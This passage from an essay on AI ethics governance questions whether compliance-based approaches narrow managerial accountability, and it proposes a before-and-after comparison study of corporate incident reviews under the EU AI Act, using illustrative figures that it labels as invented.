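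Following people over time is even harder. None of the 26 people interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) agreed to further contact, even to check the transcripts. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, noted that some of the responsible AI practitioners interviewed for one project in late 2019 had left their organisations by December 2020. If the most frustrated people leave first, a second round of interviews will show less frustration even if nothing has improved.

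The lack of a comparison group weakens the narrowing claim more than any of these problems. Suppose that 15 of 20 ethics specialists at companies with compliance programmes say that product managers never explain why they refuse a repair. To judge whether compliance makes managers less likely to explain their refusals, we would also need the figure from similar companies without a programme. If that figure is also 15 of 20, the programmes made no difference, and if it is 19 of 20, they probably helped. Interview studies almost always report only the figure for companies with programmes. Kalev and colleagues could learn more about diversity programmes because they had yearly figures from hundreds of workplaces, before and after each programme began.

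### Commercial pressure as a rival explanation

Without a comparison, it is easy to blame compliance or individual responsibility for something that commercial pressure would have caused anyway. A company rushing to release a product will tend to ignore warnings that are expensive to act on, whether it treats ethics as compliance, individual responsibility or neither. Since most of the 161 papers describe this kind of pressure, it has to be the first explanation to consider.

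The clearest testimony for the claim that treating AI ethics as compliance narrows accountability comes from three of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, who said that legal compliance had displaced their teams' other work. But those interviews took place in 2023, when technology companies were cutting ethics staff. A team that loses half its members will keep the work the law requires and drop the rest, so its members would see compliance taking over even though the cause was a smaller budget.

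The two explanations make different predictions. If commercial pressure is the cause, companies with and without a new legal duty should give little attention to harms that are legal, and all of them should give less when competition increases. If compliance narrows accountability, managers should answer for fewer of these harms after a law takes effect, and the drop should be larger at companies the law covers than at similar companies it does not cover.

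### A study that could decide it

Researchers could test this with incident reviews, the internal inquiries that many companies hold after a product causes harm or nearly does. They would compare reviews from before and after a law took effect, at companies the law covers and at similar companies it does not. The EU's AI Act is a possible case because its duties for high-risk hiring tools apply from December 2027. The comparison group could be companies that sell hiring tools only outside Europe.

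Two readers who did not know the date or the company would code each review separately, using the four questions that define an accountability relation. They would record the most senior person who had to explain a decision and whether that person answered to anyone outside their chain of command. They would also record which decisions the questions covered, such as the choice of data, the model's goal or the launch date, and what happened to the people responsible. Where the readers often disagreed, the records would be too vague to use.

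The researchers would then separate harms the law covers from lawful ones. For a hiring tool, the law would cover a bias against women with career gaps but not a bias against people who change careers. The invented figures below show the percentage of incidents in which a senior manager had to explain a decision to someone outside their chain of command.

| Companies | Type of harm | Before the law | After the law | Change in percentage points |
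|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | Discrimination the law bans | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Covered by the law | Lawful harm | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Not covered | The same kind of discrimination | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Not covered | Lawful harm | 20 | 18 | −2 |

Subtracting the change at the companies outside the law removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession or a race to release new models. In this example, the law raised the share of discrimination cases that managers answered for by 25 percentage points (30 minus 5) and lowered the share of lawful harms they answered for by 10 points (−12 minus −2). Critics and defenders would both be partly right. Adding the two results together to decide between them would be a mistake, because the career changers gain nothing when managers answer to somebody else.

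The narrowing claim would be weakened if the figure for lawful harms held steady or rose at the covered companies relative to those outside the law, and the people who had to explain themselves were at least as senior as before. It would also be weakened if the figure fell equally in both groups, since that would point to commercial pressure as the cause. If managers had almost never answered for lawful harms before the law, critics could argue only that broader accountability would have developed without it. A study like this could test that argument by checking whether accountability grew at the companies outside the law.

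The same method would work for the responsibility framing. Researchers could compare incident reviews from before and after a company appointed a responsible AI team. The team would have narrowed accountability if its specialists began answering for decisions that product managers used to explain, and strengthened it if managers kept answering for their decisions while the specialists supplied better questions.

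Companies often change their behaviour before a law takes effect, as Deng and colleagues found, so the "before" period would have to start well before 2024, when the AI Act became law. Companies outside Europe might copy European practice, which would hide part of the effect. A new law may also lead companies to record minor incidents they used to ignore. Senior managers rarely explain those, so the percentages could fall even if nobody had avoided accountability. Counting only harms above a fixed level of severity would help, but severe incidents are rare, so the study would need many companies.

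Getting access to internal documents would be the hardest part of this research. A company has little reason to give researchers documents that could be used against it in court, and its lawyers may already run its incident reviews to keep them confidential. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) surveys almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. Its organisers intend to repeat the survey, so it could show whether formal policies spread faster where a new law applies, but not who inside a company had to explain a harm.

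Regulators are better placed to collect that. The AI Act and the Illinois law SB 315 will both require some companies to report serious incidents. A regulator could add questions to the reporting form about who approved the release, who has since had to explain it, and to whom. Companies would have an incentive to name whoever looked best, so inspectors would need to check some of the answers against internal records. The answers would come too late to provide a baseline for the first laws but would provide one for later laws.
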